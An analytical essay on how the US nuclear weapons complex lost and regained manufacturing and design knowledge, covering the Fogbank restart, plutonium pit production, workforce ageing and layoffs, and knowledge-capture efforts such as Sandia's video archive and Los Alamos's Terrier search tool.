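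In 2000 NNSA began a life extension programme for the W76 and decided to make Fogbank again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA recognised from the start that this was one of the programme's highest risks. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. It planned to build a new facility early enough for two years of trial production, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

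NNSA soon dropped the substitute, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Yet NNSA had cautioned against this reasoning in its lessons-learned report on the W87, the first warhead to go through a life extension. There were better reasons for the decision too. Los Alamos's simulations could not show that the substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy strongly preferred a material that had already been through nuclear tests.

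The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved its funding to the W87 and the B61 bomb. Work resumed in 2004, and staff found that certain techniques greatly affected product quality. The retired workers may well have known this. The pilot plant did less than NNSA had planned, and GAO concluded that NNSA had missed chances to learn more before full production.

The new facility was the first that Y-12 had built for manufacturing in 30 years, so staff also lacked recent experience of opening one. The contractor underestimated the time needed to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied, and NNSA imposed stricter ones at a late stage. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute because he had no authority over the construction. The facility opened about a year after its target of March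 2005, which halved the time planned for trial production.

In March 2007 NNSA discovered that the final batches had problems. It launched an effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority across the laboratories and plants, but the effort did not produce usable material in time. The first rebuilt W76, due in September 2007, was a year late. NNSA later said it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008.

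GAO put the cost of the problems with Fogbank at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on fixing production, $23 million on reviving the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the Pantex assembly plant on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills while they waited. The total excludes the cost of building the new facility. Some accounts, including the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, mistakenly treat the full $69 million as the cost of rediscovering the process.

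The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads while it waited for the rebuilt ones. NNSA then planned to rebuild more warheads per year so it could still finish on time, which left less room for further mistakes. It delivered the last rebuilt warhead in 2018.

### The missing impurity

"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explains what went wrong. According to TWZ's account of the article, most of the people involved in the original production were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. The team followed that process in a modern facility and made a purer material than the original, but it did not work properly.

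The cause was an improved cleaning step for one of the ingredients. Modern cleaning removed more of an impurity that a later stage of the process depended on. The old method had left the right amount behind, but the original makers did not know they needed any, and nobody had documented the need for the impurity, tested for it or controlled its level.

The makers could easily have missed this. People who write a specification normally limit how much of an impurity a material may contain, and they have no reason to require a minimum amount unless they already know that the impurity does something useful. As long as the ingredient arrived in its usual state and the product passed its tests, nothing would have prompted the makers to ask whether the impurity mattered.

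The new team learned what the impurity did, which Y-12 had not known in the 1980s. It then worked out the right concentration, added the impurity in a separate step and began monitoring it. NNSA's statement that the new material is "as good as, if not better than" the original is hard for outsiders to check, but the claim that the makers now understand the process better is believable, because they can explain why they add the impurity.

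### Whether NNSA forgot the recipe

GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". NNSA denied this in August 2009, after a critical newspaper story, in a set of questions and answers reprinted in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). NNSA said it had neither lost the recipe nor forgotten how to make Fogbank. It explained that it had closed a factory and had to create a new one from scratch, and that any new process for a complex material runs into difficulties. It conceded that the departure of experienced staff had "further complicated" the work.

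The dispute between NNSA and GAO is about what counts as knowing how to make something. NNSA has a case if it means having a description of the steps, because the records were good enough for a new team to reconstruct the process. But GAO plainly meant being able to produce material that passes its tests, which is what matters for a programme with warheads to deliver. The United States could not do that on any useful scale from the closure until 2008.

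NNSA's position was also less consistent than its denial implied. In December 2008, it had told GAO that it generally agreed with the classified report summarised in the public one. According to the Washington Examiner, NNSA had also called the episode an example of "lost knowledge". Los Alamos, one of NNSA's laboratories, used the same words in the title of its article.

On the cause of the failed batches, though, NNSA may have been closer to the truth than its critics. If Y-12 had brought back all the original makers and given them the cleaner ingredient, their first batches would probably have failed too, because they did not know about the impurity either. They might still have found the answer sooner, through their experience with earlier failures rather than their memory of a recipe. The new team ran into failures similar to ones the original scientists had noted, and someone who had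 lived through those would have had an idea where to look.

Bad management is the main rival explanation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO's findings pointed to poor planning and managerial incompetence, and objected to journalists who used Fogbank to cast doubt on stockpile stewardship. GAO did observe that the one-year delay in opening the facility almost exactly matched the one-year delay to the warhead. But management explains only why a technical problem made the warhead late, not why the batches were bad. With another year, the team would have met the same problem and had time to solve it before anyone outside noticed. More work in the pilot plant might have exposed the problem even earlier, but only if the plant was using an ingredient cleaned in the new way.

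*Curating the Stockpile*, a commentary from Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, recalls that advocates of the Reliable Replacement Warhead had used Fogbank to argue that the country could not go on rebuilding old designs. The group drew the opposite conclusion from the Los Alamos article, that Y-12 only had to give Fogbank "some emphasis". The eventual success supports the group against the warhead's advocates, but "emphasis" understates the work required. Code Blue gave Fogbank plenty of emphasis and still missed its deadline, and the product was fixed by finding out why the old process had worked.

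### Knowledge the original makers never had

Fogbank is often cited as an example of lost tacit knowledge, which is partly right. People who had since retired probably knew the techniques that proved so important at the pilot plant, and an interviewer could have collected at least some of what they knew. But nobody knew the role of the impurity, so nobody could have written it down or explained it. Similarly, the physicists who copied the awkward metal frame of a working laser did not know what role the frame played.

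This limits what recording expertise can achieve. A month of interviews with the best Fogbank maker in 1989 would not have revealed the reason, because the maker could not have given it. A complete set of instructions would also have omitted it.

Records could still have helped in two ways. First, if they had described the old cleaning method exactly and the new team had copied it exactly, the product might have come out right even though nobody understood why. That success would have been fragile, because suppliers change, safety rules tighten, and eventually somebody has to alter a step. Second, the old makers could have analysed each delivery of the ingredient and filed the results, including impurities, with the test results for each batch. Even if they had never looked for a pattern, a later investigator with a failed batch could have compared the figures and seen what was missing. A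 stored sample of the old ingredient would have served the same purpose. Unlike a manual, measurements and samples preserve evidence about questions that nobody has yet thought to ask.

Continuous production would probably have protected the process better than either. If Y-12 had still been making Fogbank when it adopted the better cleaning method, the problem would have appeared soon after a single known change, while the staff had recent experience of making good batches. They could have switched back to the old method while they worked out the reason. After a gap of more than a decade, Y-12 had changed the staff, the building, the equipment and the ingredient all at once, and any of these could have caused the problem.

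### Using up the old stock

NNSA had a similar problem with the B61 bomb and resolved it without relearning how to make a material. The rebuilt bombs needed a plastic that NNSA no longer made. NNSA planned to reuse the plastic from the old bombs until tests showed that it did not work properly under certain conditions. The agency then spent $11 million trying to develop a better material but could not produce one that met the requirements.

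The programme recovered because the military dropped a requirement from the 1960s. This made the original plastic acceptable, and NNSA took what it needed from other B61 bombs it was dismantling. NNSA also had far fewer bombs to rebuild because the government had cut the stockpile. It finished on schedule, but rebuilt less than a third of the bombs originally planned, at nearly twice the cost per bomb.

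Reusing old material is reasonable when there is enough of it, and it avoids the question of whether a new version is close enough to the old. But it also means nobody practises making more. TWZ reports that Allison Bawden of GAO raised Fogbank again at a congressional hearing in March 2020, when she warned that future warheads would need newly made explosives, including some that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

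### Plutonium pits: better records, a longer restart

The makers of pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, left far more records than the makers of Fogbank did. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made almost all American pits from 1952 until 1989, when it shut down after a raid by the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Environmental Protection Agency. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes that the plant's staff had filled with data, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the boxes went to a vault after the shutdown and people nearly forgot about them.

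Los Alamos, which took over pit production, now uses those records. In the laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), Jason Kritter, who runs the division responsible for its weapons data, writes that Rocky Flats "documented every process in detail" and that the documents lead to better decisions today. Kritter is describing the value of his own division's work, and he gives no example of a mistake the records prevented. Still, a team with welding procedures and notebooks starts well ahead of one with the few records Y-12 kept for Fogbank. The notebooks may also contain raw measurements that would let someone explain a failure decades later.

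The documents alone were not enough. *Knowledge transfer* (Bartman, 2021) reports that Los Alamos also brought in former Rocky Flats employees for their experience. They had last worked at a running pit factory more than thirty years earlier, so they could not help for much longer.

In October 2024 Los Alamos produced the first war-reserve pit, meaning one that met the standard for use in the stockpile, for the W87-1, a new version of the W87. McConnell and Hoagland (2025), in *Joint Testimony Statement*, told the Senate on NNSA's behalf that this had re-established a "previously dormant manufacturing capability". Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007) had already reported the production of war-reserve pits after Rocky Flats closed, but Los Alamos had to revive the ability for a different warhead.

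Making one good pit is also much easier than making them steadily. In 2021 Los Alamos was preparing to produce 30 pits a year by 2026. By May 2025 McConnell and Hoagland expected it to be capable of that rate by 2028. They expected equipment installation to continue into the early 2030s before they could be fully confident of that rate. The work includes redesigning and refurbishing the plutonium facilities, removing old equipment and evaluating the new production line, in a different factory from the one described in the Rocky Flats files.

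People also have to learn the manual work. A newcomer can learn the steps from a welding procedure but still has to practise until the welds are good. NNSA is converting a building at Savannah River into a second pit factory, meant to make at least 50 pits a year. It opened a training centre for machinists there in 2024 and plans another, the High-Fidelity Training Center, alongside the factory.

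Fogbank's records were poor, and it took about eight years to get from the decision to restart production to a usable product. Pit production is much better documented, but more than 35 years after Rocky Flats closed, it remains far below its former scale. Pits are a far larger undertaking, involve a dangerous metal and need two expensive factories, so their slower recovery does not show that the records are useless. The 2024 pit cannot be credited to the records alone, because Los Alamos could also consult former Rocky Flats staff and had made pits of its own in the meantime.

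## How the workforce aged and what funding gaps did to it

In 2007 more than 45% of Livermore's staff with essential weapons skills were eligible to retire. Yet from 2005 to 2007 an average of only 2.9% left each year, including those who went to other jobs. Both figures come from the Defense Science Board (2008), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon.

Accounts of the ageing of the laboratories often confuse age, eligibility to retire, actual departures and test experience. A physicist of 58 may be too young for a full pension, or may qualify for one and work for another ten years. Her age also doesn't show whether she has worked on a nuclear test, since some people join in mid-career. The board counted 12,759 people with essential skills at the American laboratories and plants in 2007, but fewer than two dozen designers who had taken part in a test. The number who had taken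 a design through to a test may have been even smaller.

### What the Chiles Commission counted

In the late 1990s Congress asked for a plan to recruit and keep skilled weapons staff without nuclear testing. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, retired admiral Henry Chiles, spent a year on the plan. Its members visited all eight sites, held about 75 discussion groups with more than 1,000 staff, and met privately with at least 100 people. They also sent a questionnaire to 10,700 workers and received 5,733 replies.

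The commission's questionnaire was voluntary, and its private meetings were with staff who had asked for them, so it may have heard too much from people with a grievance. The age figures are firmer because they came from the sites themselves. More than 34% of the weapons workforce was over 50, compared with slightly over 20% of employed scientists and engineers nationally. At Y-12, the average age rose from 43 in 1989 to 48 in 1998. It would have risen by nine years if nobody had joined or left. It rose by only five partly because older people were leaving, so the slower rise was not necessarily a good sign.

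The commission's figures on designers' ages are hard to reconcile. Its main text says more than 60% of the designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65, but an appendix lists only 22 of Livermore's 56 designers (39%) as over 50. Both figures can be right only if Los Alamos's designers were much older. If Los Alamos also had 56 designers, at least 46 of them must have been between 50 and 65. That is possible, but the commission may also have counted designers in two different ways. The small number of young designers is more worrying than either percentage. Only three of Livermore's 56 were under 35, and the commission found wide agreement that a newcomer needed at least five years alongside senior designers.

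It was also hard to say who counted as a specialist. The eight sites employed about 47,000 people, of whom some 17,000 worked on weapons. About 9,000 of those had knowledge that comes only from long experience on the job. The laboratory directors put all their weapons scientists, engineers and technicians in this group, while Pantex included just 153 of its 1,795 weapons staff. The plants' totals included administrative workers, which explains part of the difference. But the directors also wanted money for hiring, which gave them a reason to include more people.

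A site can have a comfortable average age and still lose a skill that only a few people have. Managers named 43 "fragile" skills, including tritium handling at Livermore and X-ray work at Pantex, because they were worried about how few people still had them. At Y-12, more than half the machinists were over 50 and none was under 35.

The commission concluded that the weapons programme was not in crisis but would face a "crisis of talent" within 15 years unless hiring sped up. It made twelve recommendations on national commitment, management, personnel and oversight, including long-term hiring plans, more freedom for contractors to set pay, and wider use of former employees.

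### The retirements that came late

To estimate how many people the sites would need to hire, the commission assumed that everyone over 50 would retire within 12 years, but people stayed longer. According to the Defense Science Board, 40% of essential staff at the laboratories and more than 45% at the plants were over 50 by 2007. About 4,000 people, or 30% of all essential staff, could have retired, but just under 1,000 a year were leaving, including those who left for other reasons. The board noted that staying on was normal for the profession, since half of all American scientists and engineers with doctorates were still working full-time at 66.

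Late retirement gave the laboratories more time to train any successors they hired. Between 2005 and 2007, Los Alamos hired the equivalent of 3.1% of its essential staff each year and lost 5.5%. Livermore hired 2.2% and lost 2.9%. Sandia, which does not design the nuclear explosives, hired 10.7% and lost 4.0%.

The board found no evidence of the long-term planning that the Chiles Commission had called for. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Preserving a Nuclear Workforce* reported that the Pentagon had appointed Chiles to lead the new study as well, so the board was not fully independent in assessing the response to his advice.

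GAO had been much more positive three years earlier, when it judged the contractors' efforts to recruit and keep a workforce of about 10,200 "critically skilled" people "generally effective". Turnover, including retirements, was just under 4%, and the average age had held steady at about 47 since the end of 2001. From 2000 to 2003, five of the eight sites together hired 2,122 critically skilled people and lost 1,094.

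Los Alamos and Livermore were not among those five. They filled most critical posts by moving people internally, so GAO had no comparable hiring figures for them. In 2003 Los Alamos filled 631 critical posts, 550 of them with internal candidates, and GAO calculated that the laboratory hired about 0.8 people from outside for each one who left. The reassuring evidence is therefore weakest for the two laboratories that employ the designers. GAO also assumed that a critical skill took two or three years to learn on the job, far less than a designer needs.

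These measures are easy to mix up, as GAO's wording shows. GAO described 37% of the critically skilled workers as "at or near retirement age" in its summary, but said in the body of the report that these workers were over 51 and that people at the sites retired at 60 on average. Many of them could expect to work for most of another decade.

### Example: the last fully trained designers

Suppose a designer joined in 1982 at age 28 and finished ten years of training just as American testing stopped in 1992. She was 38 at the last test and is about 72 in 2026. If she retired at 60, the average age GAO reported, she left in 2014, the year the Chiles Commission's 15 years ended.

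A colleague who joined at 28 in 1987 had five years before testing ended, just long enough to become useful, and is now about 67. Another who joined at 28 in 1992, in time to help with a single test, is about 62. A survey of who had taken part in a nuclear test would count all three, although only the first had completed her training while testing continued. A laboratory could therefore still employ people who took part in the Nevada tests years after the last fully trained designer of that period had left.

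### Example: a three-year hiring freeze

One Livermore interviewee told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the two design laboratories had 70 trained designers in the late 1980s. For illustration, we can assume that 5% of a pool that size leave each year, training takes ten years, and half of all recruits complete it.

- Designers leaving: 70 × 0.05 = 3.5 a year
- Recruits needed to replace them: 3.5 ÷ 0.5 = 7 a year
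- Recruits not hired during a three-year freeze: 3 × 7 = 21
- Trained designers missing a decade later: 21 × 0.5 = 10.5, or about 10

The laboratory ends up about 15% short of trained designers. The pool stays at 70 for the first ten years because people hired before the freeze are still completing their training, so a manager who counted trained designers the year after the freeze ended would find no loss. After those ten years, nobody completes training for three years, while designers keep leaving.

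The laboratory could try to catch up by hiring 14 people a year for the next three years. The pool would still shrink, because the extra recruits would also take ten years to join it, and it would not recover until about 16 years after the freeze began. Meanwhile, senior designers would have twice the usual number of beginners to teach.

The size of the shortage depends on how fast people leave. If only 3% left each year, the laboratory would need about four recruits a year, and the same freeze would leave it about six designers short. The late retirements of the 2000s would therefore have softened the effect of earlier hiring cuts, at least for a time.

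### From an old workforce to a new one

By the 2020s, inexperience had become as much of a concern as age. Werber, Klotz and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out a 90-day study for the Pentagon in early 2021. In *Is the National Nuclear Enterprise Workforce Postured to Modernize the Triad?*, they described an "age bathtub", with many people close to retirement, many with very little experience, and few in between. They expected many of the older workers to leave soon and found only small-scale efforts to pass on their knowledge.

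The cuts of the 1990s cannot fully explain the bathtub-shaped age distribution. Someone who would have joined at 28 in 1995 would have been 54 by 2021, past mid-career. If people in their forties were scarce too, low hiring in the 2000s probably contributed. The study included only 27 interviews, and the agencies could not supply all the requested personnel data in time. It also covered mainly federal employees, so the bathtub may describe the officials who manage weapons programmes better than it describes the designers.

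The contractors have since hired many people, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) reports a growing workforce. It also concedes that lost experience is difficult to replace, and that experienced staff have to train newcomers while keeping up with their own work. The contractors now employ about 65,000 people at the sites in all jobs (Department of Energy, 2025). The Defense Science Board counted about 20,000 in 2007, but it included only weapons programme employees, so the two figures do not show that the workforce has tripled.

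About 18% of the workforce across NNSA, the laboratories and the plants is eligible to retire, and more than half has spent less than five years at its present location. These figures come from *Securing the Future* (McAllister 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that focuses on the people who protect nuclear weapons and materials.

The 18% is well below the 30% of essential staff who were eligible to retire in 2007. The two figures cover different groups, but the drop probably reflects both older people leaving and many new ones arriving. Five years at a location is an imperfect measure of experience, because a designer who moved from Livermore to Los Alamos last year would count as new, but transfers can hardly account for half the workforce.

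Measures of workforce age and retirement eligibility look better when the most experienced people leave, and would look best just after the last designer with nuclear test experience had gone. A manager who watches only these measures might mistake those departures for a sign that the problem is nearly over.

### The cuts of the 1990s

Employment in the American weapons programme peaked in 1990. It fell by 15% by 1993 and by a further 43% by 1998, according to the Chiles Commission. Managers mostly cut back on hiring and paid people to retire early. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions while more than 400 left. Y-12 hired 60 people into weapons work and lost more than 1,200. The Nevada Test Site lost over half its employees between 1993 and 1998.

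Total staff numbers could hide these losses because a new production worker would offset a departing designer in the count. The weapons workforce at Los Alamos grew by 13.5% between 1993 and 1998, partly because the laboratory took on production work.

Few of those who left had an arrangement to return. Several sites called on retired staff, but the commission found no systematic plan to recall trained people, even those who had moved to other work at the same site. The sites had also stopped visiting universities, and after several years most engineering and computing undergraduates knew little about them. Recruiting therefore remained difficult even after the sites had money to hire again.

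The best evidence that the country lost a capability comes from Y-12, which had stopped making Fogbank by the early 1990s and later struggled to make it again. Because production stopped before the later job cuts, those cuts were at most part of the cause. The evidence from Nevada is weaker. A 2001 policy review required regular practice of the key skills needed for an underground nuclear test, but the Defense Science Board found in 2008 that nobody was practicing them. The skills had probably decayed, though nobody has tried to carry out a test and failed. The commission feared a similar loss among designers but did not demonstrate one.

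### Livermore, 2006 to 2008

The government opened the contracts to run Los Alamos and Livermore to competition, and new operators took over in 2006 and 2007. Fees, taxes and pension arrangements under the new contracts added a few hundred million dollars a year to the cost of running the two laboratories, according to the Defense Science Board. Congress did not increase NNSA's budget to cover this, and the laboratories made up part of the difference by cutting staff who worked directly on weapons.

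At Livermore, temporary staff and employees who volunteered to leave went first. In May 2008 the laboratory dismissed more than 400 permanent employees. About 130 of them sued, claiming among other things that it had singled out older workers. The operator settled the case in 2015, which does not prove the claim. If it was true, the layoffs removed more experience than the same number of layoffs spread evenly across age groups would have.

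There was no general recall of the dismissed staff, and it is unclear how many of them were designers or had worked on a nuclear test. The board finished gathering evidence the month of the layoffs, so its warnings about lost skills were forecasts. No publicly known failure in Livermore's weapons work is clearly due to the layoffs, but without nuclear tests such a failure might go unnoticed.

### Dismissals and furloughs in 2025

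In February 2025, during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, NNSA fired about 350 people and then rehired them. McAllister writes that they were apparently a mix of recent hires, contractors and others, and that NNSA has felt no lasting effects from that year's cuts. NNSA funded her paper, which is a reason for some caution about this claim.

There are signs that NNSA lost people it wanted to keep. More than 130 employees accepted a government offer to resign with several months' pay, and the agency did not call them back. *NNSA Williams* (Salem, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, told lawmakers he planned to hire about 100 federal employees to rebuild the workforce after earlier losses. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $577 million for federal salaries and expenses, 10% more than the year before.

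NNSA was short of staff by its own estimate before it fired anyone. In a 2020 study, the agency estimated it would need 2,369 federal employees by 2026. McAllister notes that in its 2026 budget request, the agency aimed for 2,003, about 15% fewer.

Federal employees mostly supervise the contractors. When experienced supervisors leave, decisions may take longer or get worse. But few, if any, of these employees design warheads, so their dismissal is poor evidence about the loss of design knowledge. McAllister also reports that in the Air Force's nuclear security work, the departure of experienced civilian specialists after the 2025 cuts left gaps in knowledge and put more work on military staff. She does not identify a task that the Air Force could no longer perform.

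The furloughs that autumn affected more people but did less obvious harm. Congress failed to pass a budget on time, and on 20 October NNSA sent home about 1,400 federal employees without pay, keeping fewer than 400 at work. Most laboratory scientists kept working because the contractors employing them still had money from earlier budgets. The furloughed staff could return when the shutdown ended on 12 November.

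Three weeks is too short for anyone to forget a skill, but employees with other offers might resign and graduates might choose a more dependable employer, especially after the firings and rehirings earlier in the year. So far this is only a fear, and any effect on the supply of trained designers would not appear until the mid-2030s.

### Unpaid wages at Sarov and Snezhinsk

Russia's weapons laboratories went through a much worse financial crisis in the 1990s. Khariton's team designed the first Soviet bomb at Sarov, and the second Soviet design laboratory is at Snezhinsk. Both are closed towns that depend heavily on government money, and wages there often arrived months late after the Soviet Union collapsed. Vladimir Nechai, the director of the Snezhinsk laboratory, killed himself in October 1996, when his staff had gone months without full pay. Workers at Sarov protested over unpaid wages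 in 1998.

The laboratories had not dismissed these scientists, so they had nobody to rehire. Many stayed and found other ways to earn money. Western governments worried that some would sell their skills to states that wanted nuclear weapons, and from 1994 an international centre in Moscow paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. There are few confirmed cases of Russian designers taking their knowledge abroad, although such secret work would be hard to detect.

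There is little public evidence that Russia lost any ability to design or make warheads. Both laboratories are still working, and Russian plants are widely believed to have kept remaking old warheads, which would have given their workers regular practice. Designers who stayed without pay could also still answer colleagues' questions, which people who have been laid off usually cannot do. The crisis may have done more damage by deterring recruits. A physicist who turned down a job at Sarov at 28 in 1996 would now be 58, old enough to be running the design work and training the next generation.

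## Recording what experts know

Knowledge capture means recording what experienced staff know before they leave, through interviews, video, annotated documents or databases. The American weapons laboratories have done this on a large scale since 1994, when Sandia began a formal programme of filming its veteran engineers. They have found it much easier to make recordings than to get people to use them.

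### From the interview to the user

Someone first has to decide whom to interview and about what. *Knowledge Management* (Miller and Henderson, 2015), a presentation from Sandia and Y-12, lists this as the first of seven steps. A site can easily choose the wrong topics, because it doesn't know what it will need in twenty years. Y-12 stopped making Fogbank before anyone planned to rebuild the W76, so an interviewer at the time would have had little reason to ask about it. Los Alamos encourages staff to volunteer, and many do shortly before they retire. Relying on volunteers will miss people who leave suddenly or dislike talking about their work.

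At Sandia, each interviewee brought two colleagues to a studio. Their conversation jogged the interviewee's memory and provided a rough check on what he said. *TECH NUGGET–Knowledge Preservation* (Beardsworth, 1996) reproduces Sandia's description of the method. Interviewers asked which solutions the engineers had considered for a problem, why they chose one, and why others had failed. They often asked about the best ideas "that no one would listen to". Each person's interviews took 2 to 18 hours in total, in two-hour sessions. Panels of up to eight people discussed a whole weapon or technology for about six hours in front of an audience that could join in.

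An interviewer has to know the subject. When Sandia made a documentary about nuclear testing, Al Chabai, a veteran field tester, conducted most of the interviews. The producer did some too, but she says in Sandia National Laboratories' *Cold War Warriors* that she "just didn't have the knowledge" to ask what he knew to ask. But two experts may share an assumption and never mention it, so a beginner in the room could help by asking the obvious question. Even then, no interviewer could have learned about the impurity in Fogbank from makers who did not know that it mattered.

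A recording also needs links to the documents and data it refers to. If an engineer says that a fault first appeared in a particular batch, a viewer will want the test report for that batch. By 1996 Sandia had developed tools for linking video to reports, drawings and codes, and it expected the system to reach its full potential only when those links were in place. The links are useful only if people can find the records. In an inspection report, the National Archives criticised NNSA for having no clear method of identifying permanent records at the three laboratories and transferring them. *Audit Finds Sloppy Oversight of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) describes a later audit in which the Energy Department's inspector general found problems including decades of "slipshod bookkeeping".

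After a recording is made, a reviewer has to classify it. Nearly all of Sandia's video was classified, and a security clearance alone is not enough to see such material, because the need-to-know rule limits staff to what their own work requires. This is awkward for video because one conversation may cover several weapons, and a viewer may be entitled to hear about only one of them. A cautious reviewer could easily restrict a recording so tightly that almost none of its intended viewers could see it.

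Viewers also need an index, since few will watch 18 hours of video to find one answer. Sandia transcribed the soundtrack and linked the text to the video in two-minute blocks, so an engineer could search for a word and hear somebody say it within two minutes. The system worked best for people who already knew which word to look for. A newcomer who noticed something odd about a part but didn't know what the older engineers called it might have found nothing.

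### The video projects of the 1990s

Sandia was the first of the three laboratories to interview its weapons staff in a large, formal programme, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Physics Today Describes Effort to Save Craft of Nuclear Weaponry* (1994). The programme set out to record technical details but soon widened to include the culture of the work. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge*, Keith Johnstone, the engineer who ran the programme, said the laboratory already had plenty of drawings, reports and manuals, but asked how to record experience and, most of all, ideas.

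The other sites had projects of their own. Auditors compared them in a report from the U.S. Department of Energy (1998).

| Site | Interviews and recordings by 1998 | Archive and access |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia | More than 870 videotapes of 132 discussions, for about $4.5 million | Pilot project to make the video searchable |
| Los Alamos | About 24 videotaped panels, for about $400,000 | No plan to digitise the tapes; eight divisions had put documents online |
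| Livermore | About 200 hours of video | Searchable database of over 4,000 documents and 8,000 data files |
| Pantex | Interviews written up on paper | Pilot archive for 11 units of one weapon |
| Y-12 | A completed project that included critical production processes | No money for the planned archive |

Pantex had started with video but gave it up because its officials thought the tapes added no value. Y-12 had finished interviewing two years before NNSA decided to make Fogbank again. It is not publicly known whether those interviews covered Fogbank, but NNSA still began remaking it with few records of the process.

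The auditors found no coordinated programme. A working group with members from across the weapons complex was developing a common index and a way to enforce need-to-know rules electronically, but it had no authority over any site's spending. The department accepted the criticism, put an official in charge of archiving and promised a draft plan by January 1999. In 1999, the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise was still unsure whether the archiving had enough priority, money or staff to succeed.

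The largest collection of recorded expert knowledge came from Sandia, the laboratory that had depended least on nuclear tests. Los Alamos and Livermore, where the end of testing mattered most, recorded much less.

Johnstone's team had promised the people it interviewed that a new generation of engineers could use the material at their desks. Sandia eventually gathered more than 1,500 hours of video and put it on its classified network. McMahon (2019) reports in *Knowledge Management and Preservation in Selected Long-Term Activities* that the video remained "available but unused" for over a decade. Watching it all would take one person about nine months of full-time work.

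In 2012 Sandia brought in retirees to go through the tapes, pick out clips of five to ten minutes and sort them by subject for the Sandia Weapons Channel, an internal site modelled on YouTube. The retirees could recognise important passages because they knew the work, so the project again depended on experienced people to make the recordings usable. If Sandia had waited another twenty years, few people able to do this would have been left. McMahon gives no figures for how often staff have watched the clips since.

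### The archive at Los Alamos

Beverly Wellnitz, a secretary who joined the Los Alamos weapons programme in the 1940s without technical training, started one of the laboratory's most durable collections. She made a folder of information for each early nuclear test and added to the collection until 1987. Her filing matched the way designers think about old results, which is test by test. *National Security Research Center 2021 Strategic Plan* (Steeves, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) reports that weapons scientists were still consulting her folders in 2020.

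The National Security Research Center, which Los Alamos opened in 2019, combined her collection with the laboratory's other classified archives. Its holdings include reports, engineering drawings, photographs, microfilm and X-ray images, and most of them exist nowhere else in the American weapons complex. Very little of this was easy to find when the center opened. Steeves and colleagues estimated that staff had digitised less than 10% of the physical collections and catalogued less than 10% of what they had digitised, which means that under 1% was both.

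Cataloguing a document by hand took 10 to 30 minutes. The centre had about 2.4 million digitised documents outside its main online collection, and cataloguing those alone would take one person 200 to 600 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Researchers could not search most of the digital files themselves and had to ask a librarian. The laboratories and plants also did not know what the others held, and Steeves and colleagues say the sites repeated work as a result.

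Los Alamos also records its experts. Its Weapons Knowledge Management team has made more than 100 videos in eight years, according to the spring issue of the laboratory's magazine (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). In the same issue, Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who once directed nuclear tests, says scientists were too busy during the testing years to preserve what they knew. Knowledge passed "from one brain to another", he says, and much of it has since been lost. He urges today's staff to write down what they are doing, how and why, and to keep it all in one place.

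### Terrier

Los Alamos's newest answer to the indexing problem is Terrier, a search tool for its classified network. Its manager, Tiffany Clendenin, says human cataloguers would do the job better but would need about 2,000 years to index eight decades of documents. She is presumably counting one person's work, so a hundred cataloguers could finish in about twenty years if the laboratory could find them, get them security clearances, and stop producing new documents.

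The developers began by interviewing weapons experts about the main concepts in their field and how they relate. They turned the answers into a knowledge graph, a map of terms and connections that a computer can use. Older text-recognition software often misread typed and handwritten pages, so the team scanned them again with better tools. Large language models now summarise each document and pick out keywords. Weapons experts can review the results, but they can hardly check all of the more than two million documents, and an error in a summary or keyword could hide a useful report from anyone searching for it.

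Users type questions into Terrier as they would into a chatbot. The software finds relevant documents and replies with results from them, rather than a general answer composed by the language model. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Users can then ask follow-up questions to narrow or widen the search. A newcomer who doesn't know the right technical term is more likely to find useful documents this way than with a keyword search.

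An answer tied to a source document is easier to check, but the document may be wrong. If a 1960 report contained a confident explanation of why the redesigned W52 would work, Terrier could reproduce it accurately, but the user would also need the later report of the failed test. A newcomer might stop at the first convincing answer because, unlike an experienced designer, they wouldn't know to look for the later report.

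The laboratory also had to ensure that Terrier's users had the clearance and the need-to-know for the files they opened. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers, and someone who finds nothing may not know whether the document is missing or restricted. A librarian with wider access can partly solve this problem by telling the user whom to ask for permission. Looser rules would help honest users, but they would also help a spy, who could search in an afternoon what once took years to collect. Terrier opened to researchers only recently, and Los Alamos plans to add more collections.

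### Facts, reasons and judgment

In a hypothetical example, a plant must reject any part with a scratch deeper than a certain limit. The limit is a fact, and a drawing records it better than an interview does. The reason for the limit may be that the gauges of 1975 could not measure anything shallower. Probably no document records that reason, but a retired engineer could explain it in a minute. The rule does not cover a part with two shallow scratches close together, so deciding whether to accept one takes judgment.

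Documents preserve facts well if staff can find them, but some facts are easier to learn from an object. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Hardware from old nuclear weapons systems becomes valuable teaching resource*, John Whitley, a manager there, says people can often learn much more by picking up and examining old parts than from drawings and reports alone.

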